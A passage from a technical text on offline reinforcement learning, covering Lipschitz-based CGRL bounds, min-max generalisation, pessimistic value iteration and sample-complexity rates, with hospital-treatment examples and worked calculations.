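| B | −1.0 | 1.2 | A |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | C |
| D | −2.5 | 1.0 | C |

After one step, the chain that starts with C is ahead. But the smallest gap from C to a good second reward is 0.9, so the chain from A to B is ahead after two steps.

The computation grows with the square of the number of records and in proportion to the horizon. For four actions, 25 steps and 164,836 records, the search examines about $6.5\times10^{11}$ joins between records. Checking every plan separately would take far more computation, because there are about $10^{15}$ plans, each with many possible chains. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that very large data sets may still make the search impractical, and propose keeping only the most informative records for a given starting state.

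### How dense the records must be

The bounds approach the true returns as the records fill the state space. Fonteneau and colleagues measure the remaining gaps by the *sample sparsity* $\alpha^*$, the largest distance from any state to the nearest record of some action:

$$\alpha^*=\max_a\,\sup_s\,\min_{i:\,a_i=a}\|s-s_i\|.$$

To see how sparsity limits the error, follow the plan's true trajectory and at each state use the nearest record with the right action. The recorded reward differs from the true one by at most $L_\rho\alpha^*$. Each record ends within $L_f\alpha^*$ of the next true state, and the next record begins within $\alpha^*$ of that state, so no jump is longer than $(1+L_f)\alpha^*$. Adding up the errors gives

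$$J-B\le C\alpha^*,\qquad C=TL_\rho+(1+L_f)\sum_{N=1}^{T}L_{Q_N}.$$

The central inequality gives a condition under which CGRL finds an optimal plan. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference in return between an optimal plan and the best suboptimal plan. If $C\alpha^*<\varepsilon$, the chosen plan is optimal, because it loses at most $C\alpha^*$ and every suboptimal plan loses at least $\varepsilon$.

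For the robot on the line, $C=2+2(1+2)=8$. If the best plan beats the next one by 0.2, the condition requires $\alpha^*$ to be below 0.025, so the data must include records of each action at intervals slightly under 0.05 units. This requirement is harder to meet in higher dimensions, because halving the spacing of a grid takes four times as many records in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten.

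The bound for a particular plan can still be tight when this condition fails, even if most of the state space is empty, because it depends on the jumps in one chain of records from one starting state. Fonteneau and colleagues contrast this with a guarantee for fitted Q iteration with certain smooth regressions. That guarantee subtracts $(C_1T+C_2T^2)\alpha^*$ from the estimated return, so a single gap anywhere lowers it, even one that the policy never approaches.

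### The puddle-world experiment

Fonteneau and colleagues tested CGRL on a variant of *puddle world*, a standard navigation problem. A robot on a plane starts at (0.35, 0.65) and makes 25 moves of length 0.1 in any of four directions. Rewards peak at about 32 near (1, 1). Two long, narrow puddles cross between the start and this area, each with a reward of about −450 at its centre, so the best plan goes around them.

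Fonteneau and colleagues used two data sets. The full set had a transition for each of the four actions at every point on a 203 by 203 grid, 164,836 in total. The grid covered a square with sides of length 5, which contains every place the robot can reach in 25 moves. For the reduced set, they removed every transition that began in either of two strips covering the puddles. They compared their method with fitted Q iteration, which used ensembles of randomised regression trees, as in the work by Ernst and colleagues.

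| Data | CGRL | Fitted Q iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Goes around the puddles | Goes around, with a similar return |
| Grid without the puddle records | Goes around the puddles | Crosses them, with a much lower return |

The regression trees in fitted Q iteration filled the empty strips with values from the harmless ground next to them. This is the same mistake as giving drug B to patients with failing kidneys because it worked for healthier ones. CGRL had no more information about the strips than fitted Q iteration, but their distance from the nearest records lowered its bound on the return of every plan that crossed them.

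The experiment shows how the two methods behave when data are missing, but not how often that matters. Fonteneau and colleagues drew the trajectories from one starting state and reported no returns. They also removed exactly the records whose absence would cause errors in a method that extrapolates from neighbours. CGRL would also have avoided the strips if they had contained a large reward instead of a puddle.

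### A vacuous bound with a useful ranking

The paper calls the bound in this experiment "rather conservative" but does not give its value. The appendix contains all the figures needed to compute it, and the calculation below uses them. Fonteneau and colleagues do not report this result.

The robot's moves do not stretch or shrink distances, so $L_f=1$ and a jump with $N$ steps left incurs a penalty of $NL_\rho$ per unit of length. In the appendix, $L_\rho$ is 1,374,200. The starting point is in the middle of a grid cell, about 0.0174 from the nearest records. With 25 steps left, the first jump therefore adds a penalty of $25\times1{,}374{,}200\times0.0174$, or about 598,000. A move of 0.1 covers 4.06 grid spacings, so each of the 24 later jumps is at least 0.00148 long, and together they add at least 609,000.

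The bound for any plan therefore cannot be much above −1.2 million. Each reward is at most about 32 and at least about −900, even if both puddles were deepest at the same point, so every return over 25 steps must lie between roughly −22,500 and 800. The bound is valid but vacuous, because it is more than fifty times as negative as the bottom of that range.

Part of the problem is that the constant is needlessly large, at more than 75 times the steepest slope of the reward function. But even dividing the penalties by 75 would leave about 16,000, and a guarantee that the return is at least −15,000 would be of little use to someone hoping for a few hundred.

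CGRL nevertheless chose well, because its choice depends on the differences between bounds. On the full grid, the chain with the lowest total penalty has one jump of 0.0174 and 24 jumps of 0.00148 for every plan, so the penalties cancel when the method compares plans. Using any record other than the nearest would add almost 30,000 to the penalty, more than the whole range of possible returns. The method therefore picks the plan with the highest sum of recorded rewards along these nearest records, just as a standard nearest-record method would.

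Without the puddle records, the penalties are no longer equal. If the robot first moves right, the chain of records puts it at a horizontal position of about 0.46, in the middle of the empty strip from 0.4 to 0.5. The nearest remaining record is on the far side, about 0.048 away. With 24 steps left, the penalty for this jump is about 1.58 million, compared with 49,000 for a jump on the full grid. No reward could offset the difference, so CGRL discards every plan that needs a record from inside a strip and chooses the most rewarding of the others.

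This explanation depends on the regular grid. In an irregular data set, jump lengths vary by chance. With $L_\rho$ at 1.37 million, an extra distance of only 0.017 before the last step lowers the bound by as much as the difference between the best and worst returns imaginable. CGRL would then select mostly for short jumps, and rewards would have little effect. An oversized constant did no harm in the experiment, but it could easily cause harm with data from a real robot, which tend to be dense along the robot's usual routes and sparse elsewhere.

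### The worst environment that fits the data

A bound can be low because the data allow a terrible outcome or because the formula subtracts more than it needs to. To separate these causes, *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) defines a *compatible environment* as any pair of next-state and reward functions that reproduces all the records and respects both Lipschitz constants. A plan's lowest return in any compatible environment is the best lower bound that the data and assumptions can justify. *Min-max generalisation* means choosing the plan with the highest such bound.

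The true environment is compatible, so this worst-case return is a valid bound. CGRL's bound can't exceed it, because its proof uses only the records and the Lipschitz constants, so it holds in every compatible environment. For the robot on the line, the two bounds are equal for both leading plans. In the worst case for two moves to the right, the first reward is 0.4, the robot lands at 1.2 instead of 1.1, and the second reward is 0.8.

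Only the states on the plan's trajectory affect its return, so there is no need to search over all compatible functions. Fonteneau and colleagues prove that it is enough to search for the $T$ states and $T$ rewards of the worst trajectory, subject to the Lipschitz inequalities among these points and between them and the records. If a trajectory satisfies all the inequalities, some compatible functions defined on the whole space produce it.

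The smaller problem is still hard. Its constraints are not convex, so a standard solver may stop at an environment that is bad but not the worst, and the value it reports would then be too high to serve as a lower bound. *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, 2012) proves that the problem is NP-hard, even with two steps and a single record of the second action, so no fast method can solve every case exactly unless P = NP. In that two-step case, each record of the first action confines the next state to a ball, and the solver has to find the point in the intersection of the balls that is farthest from the single record of the second action. *Lipschitz Robust Control from Off-Policy Trajectories* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues) notes that although computing the value of the bound is hard, finding the best plan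 might still be easy in some cases.

An approximation has to err on the low side to stay valid. A *relaxation* does this by dropping or weakening constraints. This adds environments that the data exclude, so the lowest return can fall but cannot rise.

The *trust-region relaxation* keeps one record for each constraint and tries all combinations. For two steps it gives

$$\max_k\big[r_k-L_\rho\|s-s_k\|\big]+\max_{i,j}\big[r_j-L_\rho\big(\|s'_i-s_j\|+L_f\|s-s_i\|\big)\big],$$

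where $k$ and $i$ run over the records of the first action and $j$ over those of the second. CGRL's bound has the same two parts but must use the same record for $k$ and $i$. The trust-region bound can take the first reward from one record and the next state from another. Working through the formulas for longer plans shows that this freedom still applies only to the first step, so the gain is usually small.

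The *Lagrangian relaxation* keeps all the records. It replaces the constraints with penalties for violating them, and sets the penalties to make the bound as high as possible. Solvers can do this in polynomial time. Unlike the other two bounds, it can combine several records to locate the same state.

A fifth record in the robot example shows the difference. Suppose that moving right from −0.2 gave a reward of 0.7 and led to 0.8. For two moves to the right, the bounds are now:

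| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| CGRL | 1.2 |
| Trust-region relaxation | 1.3 |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 1.5 |
| Exact worst case | 1.5 |

The new record guarantees a first reward of at least 0.5, but CGRL can use this only with a worse prediction of the next state. Record A puts the next position between 1.0 and 1.2, and the new record puts it between 0.6 and 1.0. The next position must therefore be 1.0, where the reward in record B is exactly 1.0. The Lagrangian relaxation finds this by combining the two intervals, but the trust-region relaxation considers them one at a time.

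The four bounds always come in this order, and none exceeds the true return. Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues state this for two steps in *Généralisation Min Max pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement Batch et Déterministe*. Fonteneau and colleagues extended both relaxations and the ordering to any horizon in a 2013 sequel with the same main title.

The 2012 paper also compares the bounds on a small problem with two steps, two actions and a two-dimensional state. The reward is the sum of the two coordinates, and one action increases both. The data sets had from 2 to 450 transitions. On regular grids, the relaxations' bounds were never below CGRL's, and all three methods chose plans with the same return. On 100 random samples of each size, the Lagrangian bound was the tightest on average and its plans had higher returns. The trust-region bound stayed close to CGRL's, as expected from the formula.

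This fits the point that uneven spacing in the data hurts a method less if it combines records. But the test is very easy. The reward does not depend on the action taken, so only the first of the two actions affects the return, and the possible returns are about 2.31 and 2.94.

Tighter bounds also take more computation. Fonteneau and colleagues propose computing the relaxed bound for every plan and choosing the plan with the best one, which is feasible for four plans but not for the $10^{15}$ plans in puddle world. CGRL's shortest-path search requires a bound that splits into a separate term for each jump, and the Lagrangian bound does not split this way because it uses all the records at once.

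### Limits of the method

The guarantee holds only if both constants are large enough. Recorded data give only a lower limit on each constant, because the functions may change faster somewhere between the recorded states. In the robot example, the steepest change in reward between two records of the same action is 0.5 over a distance of 0.9, so $L_\rho$ is at least 0.56. If the analyst used 0.56 instead of 1, the bounds would be 1.33 for two moves to the right and 1.40 for two to the left, and the choice would change. If the true constant is 1, the bound of 1.40 is not valid, because the return from moving left twice could be as low as 1.0.

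A single constant also has to cover the whole state space, so the edges of the puddles, which are far steeper than the rest of the plane, set the penalty everywhere, including on flat ground.

Penalties grow with the horizon at a rate that depends on $L_f$. The table shows the penalty for the first jump as a multiple of $L_\rho$.

| $L_f$ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
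| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 13.2 | 113 | 50,500 |

When $L_f$ is below 1, small differences die out and the penalty for a jump levels off as the plan gets longer. When $L_f$ is above 1, the penalty grows exponentially, and a long plan has a useful guarantee only if its jumps are tiny. This is possible when the records contain long unbroken runs, because joining consecutive steps within a run adds no penalty.

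CGRL's plans are *open-loop*, meaning that the robot carries out a list of actions without checking where it is. In a deterministic environment with a known start, the best such plan does as well as any policy that reacts to the state. But CGRL may not find the best plan, and the robot ignores what it could learn on the way. Fonteneau and colleagues suggest replanning after every step and leave the study of its performance to further research.

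The formula for the penalty coefficients shows that replanning over the remaining steps can't lower the guarantee. If the first jump has length $d$, its penalty is $L_{Q_T}d=L_\rho d+L_fL_{Q_{T-1}}d$. The first term allows for a reward up to $L_\rho d$ below the recorded one, and the second for landing up to $L_fd$ away from the recorded next state. The reward received plus the new bound for the remaining steps is therefore at least the old bound.

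The most serious restriction is that the environment must be deterministic. CGRL treats every record as exact, so it gives full weight to a reward that was high by luck. The search for the chain with the highest bound then favours lucky records, which reintroduces the optimiser's curse. In a random environment, a valid bound has to account for chance in the records as well as the distance between them.

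## Computing the bound step by step in a random environment

The same treatment can help one hospital patient and fail another, so the average outcome in the records is only an estimate. Its error also carries into the estimates for earlier days, which are computed from it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, compute the estimates from the last step back to the first and subtract a penalty for possible error from the estimate for every state and action.

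### Pessimistic value iteration

Suppose the task lasts $H$ steps and every reward is between 0 and 1. At step $h$, the exact Bellman backup of a value function $V$ is $\mathcal{T}_hV(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_h+V(s')]$. The hospital can only estimate it, for example by averaging $r_h+V(s')$ over the recorded patients who received treatment $a$ in state $s$ at that step. Let $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_hV$ be the estimate and $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ the penalty. *Pessimistic value iteration* (PEVI) then works as follows:

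1. Set $\hat V_{H+1}(s)=0$ for every state, because no reward follows the last step.
2. Starting with $h=H$, compute $\hat{\mathcal{T}}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for every state and action.
3. Raise negative results to 0 and lower any above $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay. This gives $\hat Q_h(s,a)$.
4. In each state, let $\hat\pi_h(s)$ be the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be that highest value.
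5. Go back one step and repeat from 2 until $h=1$.

Without the penalty, this would be a standard batch method. The penalty has to be what Jin and colleagues call an *uncertainty quantifier*. With probability at least $1-\xi$, it must satisfy

$$\big|\hat{\mathcal{T}}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)-\mathcal{T}_h\hat V_{h+1}(s,a)\big|\le\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for all states, actions and steps at once, where $\xi$ is the accepted probability of failure. Each penalty covers only the error made in one backup. It does not have to cover errors in $\hat V_{h+1}$, which earlier rounds of the calculation have already dealt with.

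Jin and colleagues require only that the rewards and next states in the records follow the environment's probabilities given the recorded state and action. Doctors may even change how they choose treatments as they learn from earlier patients, as long as they don't react to unrecorded signs that affect the outcome.

### Why the result is a lower bound

If the penalties hold, $\hat V_1$ never exceeds the true value of the policy that PEVI returns. The proof is by induction from the last step. Let $V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)$ be the true expected reward from step $h$ onwards under $\hat\pi$.

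1. After the last step, $\hat V_{H+1}$ and $V_{H+1}^{\hat\pi}$ are both zero.
2. Suppose $\hat V_{h+1}\le V_{h+1}^{\hat\pi}$ in every state. The estimated backup is too high by at most $\Gamma_h$, so after the subtraction it is no higher than $\mathcal{T}_h\hat V_{h+1}$. Raising a negative result to zero is harmless because rewards are never negative.
3. The backup of a smaller function is smaller, so $\mathcal{T}_h\hat V_{h+1}\le\mathcal{T}_hV_{h+1}^{\hat\pi}$. For the action that $\hat\pi$ takes, the right-hand side is $V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)$. Therefore $\hat V_h(s)\le V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)$, and the argument moves back one step.

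*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves the same property for a version of the method with discounted rewards.

### The guarantee

The loss compared with a comparator policy $\pi_c$ depends on how far $\hat V_1$ can fall below the comparator's return. At each step, $\hat V_h$ is at least the value of $\hat Q_h$ for the comparator's action. That value is at most $2\Gamma_h$ below the exact backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, because the estimate may be too low by $\Gamma_h$ and the method then subtracts another $\Gamma_h$. The shortfall at step $h$ is therefore at most $2\Gamma_h$ plus the expected shortfall at the next step. Adding these up along the comparator's path, and using $\hat V_1\le V_1^{\hat\pi}$, gives

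$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the comparator visits. Jin and colleagues state the result for the best policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a discounted version holds for any policy.

Jiang and Xie's inequality for fitted Q iteration has a second term that accounts for overestimates along the learned policy's path. Valid penalties remove this term because they keep $\hat Q_h$ from exceeding its exact backup. Jin and colleagues call the term *spurious correlation* because the chosen policy and the errors in its estimate come from the same data.

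### A two-step example

Suppose a patient receives one of two treatments, $a$ or $b$, with no reward at the first step. Each leads to a different state with only one follow-up treatment and a final reward between 0 and 1. For simplicity, let the penalty be $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records of the treatment in that state.

| | Starting with $a$ | Starting with $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the first treatment | 400 | 100 |
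| Records of the follow-up treatment | 400 | 4 |
| Average final reward | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Bound at the second step | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Bound at the first step | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |

PEVI picks $a$ because treatment $b$ leads to a state with only four records. Treatment $b$ itself has 100 records and a penalty of only 0.10. If the method applied penalties only at the first step, $b$ would score 0.80 and $a$ would score 0.55.

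More records of $b$ at the first step would not help on their own, because its bound could not rise above 0.40 even with unlimited data there. Twelve records of the follow-up treatment with the same average would raise the bound to 0.51.

A later penalty lowers the bound in proportion to the probability of reaching the state where it applies. If $b$ led to the poorly sampled state only 10% of the time, the penalty of 0.50 there would lower the bound at the first step by 0.05. A policy can therefore take actions that might lead to poorly sampled states without lowering its bound much, as long as it rarely enters them.

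The guarantee is useful for only one of the two comparators. It limits the loss compared with $b$ to $2(0.10+0.50)=1.2$, which is vacuous because no return exceeds 1, and $b$ may well be the better treatment. A penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ is also too small for 95% joint confidence in the four averages. Hoeffding's inequality requires about $1.59/\sqrt n$, which lowers the bounds to 0.44 and 0 but does not change the choice.

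### Penalties from counts

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $n_h(s,a)$ the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Each target $r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every combination of state, action and step gives the penalty

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=(H-h+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAH/\xi)}{2\,n_h(s,a)}}.$$

The factor in front is the range of the remaining return, so a record near the start of the task has a larger margin than one near the end. The logarithm is needed for all the bounds to hold at once. If a pair has no records, the penalty is the full range and the pair's value becomes 0. Drug B for patients with failing kidneys would get a value of 0, whereas fitted Q iteration extrapolated to 8.

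Like Buckman and colleagues' formula, this one is valid only for a value function fixed in advance, but PEVI computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ from the records. One solution is to use a separate part of the records for each step. With 20 steps, every count falls to about a twentieth and the penalties become 4.5 times larger. Another solution is to widen the penalties until they hold for every possible value function, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$, according to Rashidinejad and colleagues.

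For a ward with 100 states, two treatments, 20 days and $\xi=0.05$, the penalty on the first day is about $49/\sqrt n$. Reducing it to 1 takes about 2,400 records of a pair on that day. Even if every pair on the comparator's path had 2,400 records on every day, the guarantee would only limit the loss to 21, which is no use because the loss can't exceed 20. Limiting the loss to 2 would take about 264,000 records of each pair per day. The bound is loose partly because the method adds up the margins as if the errors were unfavourable at every step. A single bound on the whole policy's value can partly avoid this.

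The published constants are larger still. Rashidinejad and colleagues split the data into batches, one for each round of a discounted calculation, and use the penalty

$$b_t(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{\max(m_t(s,a),1)}},$$

where $m_t(s,a)$ counts the records of the pair in batch $t$ and $L$ is 2,000 times a logarithm. With $\gamma=0.9$, a million transitions and the same ward, each batch has about 7,200 transitions. Even a pair that filled a whole batch would have a penalty of nearly 20, twice the highest possible return. All values would stay at zero, and the algorithm would return its starting policy, which is the most common treatment for each state in the initial batch. The constant makes the proof work, but in practice an analyst would have to use a smaller one.

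### Penalties from linear regression

Counts are useless if most patients are in a state nobody has recorded. A regression can use records from similar patients, but its penalty has to measure how similar they are. Jin and colleagues derive such a penalty for *linear* environments. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its *features* $\phi(s,a)$, and the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The exact backup of any value function is then also linear in the features, so a linear regression can represent it without systematic error.

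The method fits $r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ to the features by ridge regression, which adds a small term to keep the coefficients from growing too large. The penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad\Lambda_h=\lambda I+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\,\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)^\top.$$

Here $K$ is the number of recorded patients, and $s_h^k$ and $a_h^k$ are the state and treatment of patient $k$ at step $h$. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge term. The square root is large if $\phi(s,a)$ points in a direction with little data. Multiplying the square root by $\beta$ gives a margin for the value.

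Suppose there are two features, all 99 records have the features (1, 0), and $\lambda=1$. Then $\Lambda_h$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal.

| Features of the pair | Penalty |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10β |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.61β |
| (0, 1) | 1.00β |

A pair that never appears in the data still has a small penalty if its features are (1, 0). If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the penalty becomes $\beta/\sqrt{n_h(s,a)+\lambda}$, which is the count-based penalty apart from the constants.

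The features therefore determine which records count as evidence. If they leave out kidney function, the records of healthy patients who received drug B will shrink its penalty for patients with failing kidneys. The linear assumption is then false, and the formula can't be used to detect this.

For the guarantee, Jin and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)}$, where their theorem leaves the constant $c$ unspecified. The factor $d$ arises partly because the method reuses the same records at every step. Splitting the data by step reduces this factor to $\sqrt d$ but leaves fewer records for each regression. Splitting is worthwhile when there are more features than steps.

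They also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on coverage. For any algorithm, there is a linear environment and a data set for which the expected ratio of its loss to the summed square roots along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. In their construction, the first action determines the chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step rather than one that gives no reward. The two best actions have similar chances, and no algorithm can reliably tell them apart from the data. PEVI's upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $\beta$, up to constants, so there is room for improvement when $d$ or $H$ is large.

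### From penalties to a number of transitions

The guarantee also shows how much data a finite problem needs. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of transitions it needs to bring its loss below $\varepsilon$ with high probability. We estimate it by ignoring constants and logarithms and taking the count-based penalty to be $H/\sqrt n$.

Let $d_h(s)$ be the probability that the comparator is in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $C$ be its concentrability coefficient, taken over all steps. With $K$ recorded patients, there are about $K\,d_h(s)/C$ or more records of the comparator's action in that state. Its expected penalty at step $h$ is therefore at most about

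$$\sum_s d_h(s)\,\frac{H}{\sqrt{K\,d_h(s)/C}}=H\sqrt{\frac CK}\sum_s\sqrt{d_h(s)}\le H\sqrt{\frac{SC}{K}}.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of the $S$ states add up to one. Summing over $H$ steps gives a loss of about $H^2\sqrt{SC/K}$. To keep this below $\varepsilon$, the hospital needs about $H^4SC/\varepsilon^2$ patients, or $H^5SC/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. If it splits the data by step, it needs $H$ times as many, or about $H^6SC/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

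Halving the loss takes four times the data. The number of possible treatments appears only in the logarithm, because the data need to include only the one treatment the comparator picks in each state.

### From expert data to broad data

For discounted tasks, $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that their method's expected loss is at most of the order of

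$$\sqrt{\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions and $C$ is the best policy's coefficient. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. They were mainly interested in how this changes as the data go from pure expert records, where $C=1$, to records that cover many different actions.

Copying the expert already works well with expert data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their method's loss then shrinks faster, at a rate of about $S/((1-\gamma)^4N)$, so halving the loss takes only twice the data. This rate holds only if the coefficient exceeds 1 by no more than an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, so the number of records that deviate from the best policy must stay nearly constant as the data grow.

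The simplest case, with one state and one decision, shows a weakness of the pessimistic method. If the hospital knows that the best treatment makes up more than half of the records, it can pick the most common treatment. With 100 records, of which 80% on average are of the best treatment, the expected loss of this rule is below one billionth. The guaranteed bound on the pessimistic choice's loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the method's confidence level achieves the best rate for both expert and broad data.

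With two or more states and still only one decision per patient, copying the most common treatment can work badly, because the best treatment may be common overall but rare in some states. For any coefficient $C$ between 1 and 2, there is a problem where the copying rule's loss is at least $C-1$ in the limit of unlimited data. The pessimistic method's loss is at most of the order of $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N}+S/N$. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case, and the pessimistic method can be run without knowing $C$.

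For tasks with several steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the loss do not match in the range between nearly pure expert data and coefficients clearly above 1. The upper bound for their method contains $C$, but the lower bound for all methods contains $C-1$. They conjecture that the pessimistic method is optimal here too, and support this with a three-step example. The difficulty is that a rarely recorded treatment can still look good if it leads to a state with a high estimated value, so comparing the penalties for the two treatments is not enough.

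### The best possible rate

The *minimax rate* is the amount of data that the best possible method needs on the hardest problem of a given size. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that pessimistic value iteration can reach it, apart from constants and logarithms. Their method is *model-based*, meaning that it first estimates the transition probabilities from the records and then works with the estimated environment. It needs about

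$$\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ transitions for discounted tasks and }\ \frac{H^4SC}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for tasks with } H \text{ steps.}$$

The power of $H$ is higher because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so each step needs its own records. For discounted tasks, the new rate is lower than the general rate of Rashidinejad and colleagues by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. One of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from using all the records in every round instead of splitting them. Li and colleagues prove that this reuse is safe even though it makes the value function and the averages depend on the same data.

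The other half comes from a better penalty. Hoeffding's inequality allows for next values anywhere in their range, even if all the likely next states are about equally good. A *Bernstein penalty* uses the variance of the next values instead. Its main part is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(NH/\xi)}{n_h(s,a)}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big)},$$

where the variance is over the recorded next states of the pair and $c$ is a constant. A further term of order $H/n_h(s,a)$, with a logarithm, allows for errors in the estimated variance. If a treatment always leads to states of equal value, only this smaller term remains.

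The improvement comes from bounding the sum of the variances over a whole task. The total reward is between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. This variance is the sum of the variances that arise at the individual steps, so the typical standard deviation at one step is at most about $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. This reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of $H$.

Li and colleagues also use a less strict measure of coverage, which caps the best policy's visit share $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ in the concentrability coefficient at $1/S$. For example, suppose the best policy spends 90% of its time in one of 100 states and divides the rest evenly among the others. In the data, which contain only the best treatments, that state makes up 9% and the others share the rest evenly. The usual coefficient is 10, but the clipped one is only 0.11, so the required amount of data falls by a factor of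 90. Less data is enough because 9% of it is plenty for estimating the value of one state. Li and colleagues warn that real data seldom have the structure that makes this coefficient very small.

On favourable data, a bound can still be tighter than a worst-case rate. For example, with 100 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $C=1$, Rashidinejad and colleagues' rate for expert data gives a smaller bound on the loss than Li and colleagues' rate once there are more than about 10 million transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

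### Pessimistic Q-learning

Q-learning, which learns from one transition at a time, does not estimate transition probabilities. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to each update. After the $n$-th record of a pair at step $h$, the new estimate is

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a)+\eta_n\big[r_h+V_{h+1}(s')-b_n\big],$$

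with step size $\eta_n=(H+1)/(H+n)$ and a penalty $b_n$ proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/n}$, apart from a logarithm. The step size gives more weight to recent records, whose targets use better estimates of later values. As a result, the estimate relies on only about $n/H$ of the $n$ records, which is why the penalty contains $H^3$ and not $H^2$.

The method reads the data once and needs about $H^6SC/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. Shi and colleagues reduce the noise with *reference values*, which are earlier estimates of the value function that stay fixed for a while. The algorithm can average these over many records, so it only has to use recent records to estimate the small difference between the current and reference values. This version needs about $H^4SC/\varepsilon^2+H^5SC/\varepsilon$ transitions. It reaches the minimax rate only if the hospital's target loss is below about $1/H$.

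The table compares the formulas for a task with 20 steps and an accepted loss of 1, which is 5% of the highest possible return. The last column gives multiples of the minimax rate.

| Method | Transitions needed | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with Hoeffding penalties, data split by step | $H^6SC/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | $H^6SC/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with reference values | $H^4SC/\varepsilon^2+H^5SC/\varepsilon$ | 21 |
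| Value iteration with Bernstein penalties | $H^4SC/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |

These multiples leave out constants, which differ between the methods and can be huge. For discounted tasks, Li and colleagues say a constant of about three million is sufficient, and call it conservative. A hospital can use the formulas to see how its need for data grows as the task gets longer or coverage gets worse, but not to calculate how many patients it needs.

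## Computing one bound for a whole policy

The penalties in pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) allow for the worst error at every state-action pair at once, even if the data rule out that combination of errors. Bounding a policy's total return directly can avoid this.

Suppose the ward treats each patient for one day, and patients with good and poor kidney function are equally common. A new treatment has a mean reward of $0.56+0.6\theta$ for those with good function and $0.56-0.6\theta$ for those with poor function. The records show only that $\theta$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The standard treatment has a mean reward of 0.40 for everyone.

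| Policy | Bound with separate penalties | Bound on the whole return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment for all | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New treatment for good kidney function only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New treatment for poor kidney function only | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New treatment for all | 0.26 | 0.56 |

A *pointwise* method, which penalises each pair separately, gives the new treatment a bound of 0.26 for both types and picks the standard treatment. This assumes $\theta$ is −0.5 for one type and 0.5 for the other, but $\theta$ is a single number. Its effects therefore cancel when everyone receives the new treatment, and the average reward is 0.56 whatever $\theta$ is.

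The better bound applies only to the average across patients. If $\theta$ is 0.5, patients with poor kidney function get 0.26 from the new treatment instead of 0.40. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each group has a reason to keep the separate penalties.

### Keeping every value function that fits the data

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. The analyst supplies a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. For a policy $\pi$, the exact backup of a candidate $f$ is

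$$\mathcal T^\pi f(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi)\big],$$

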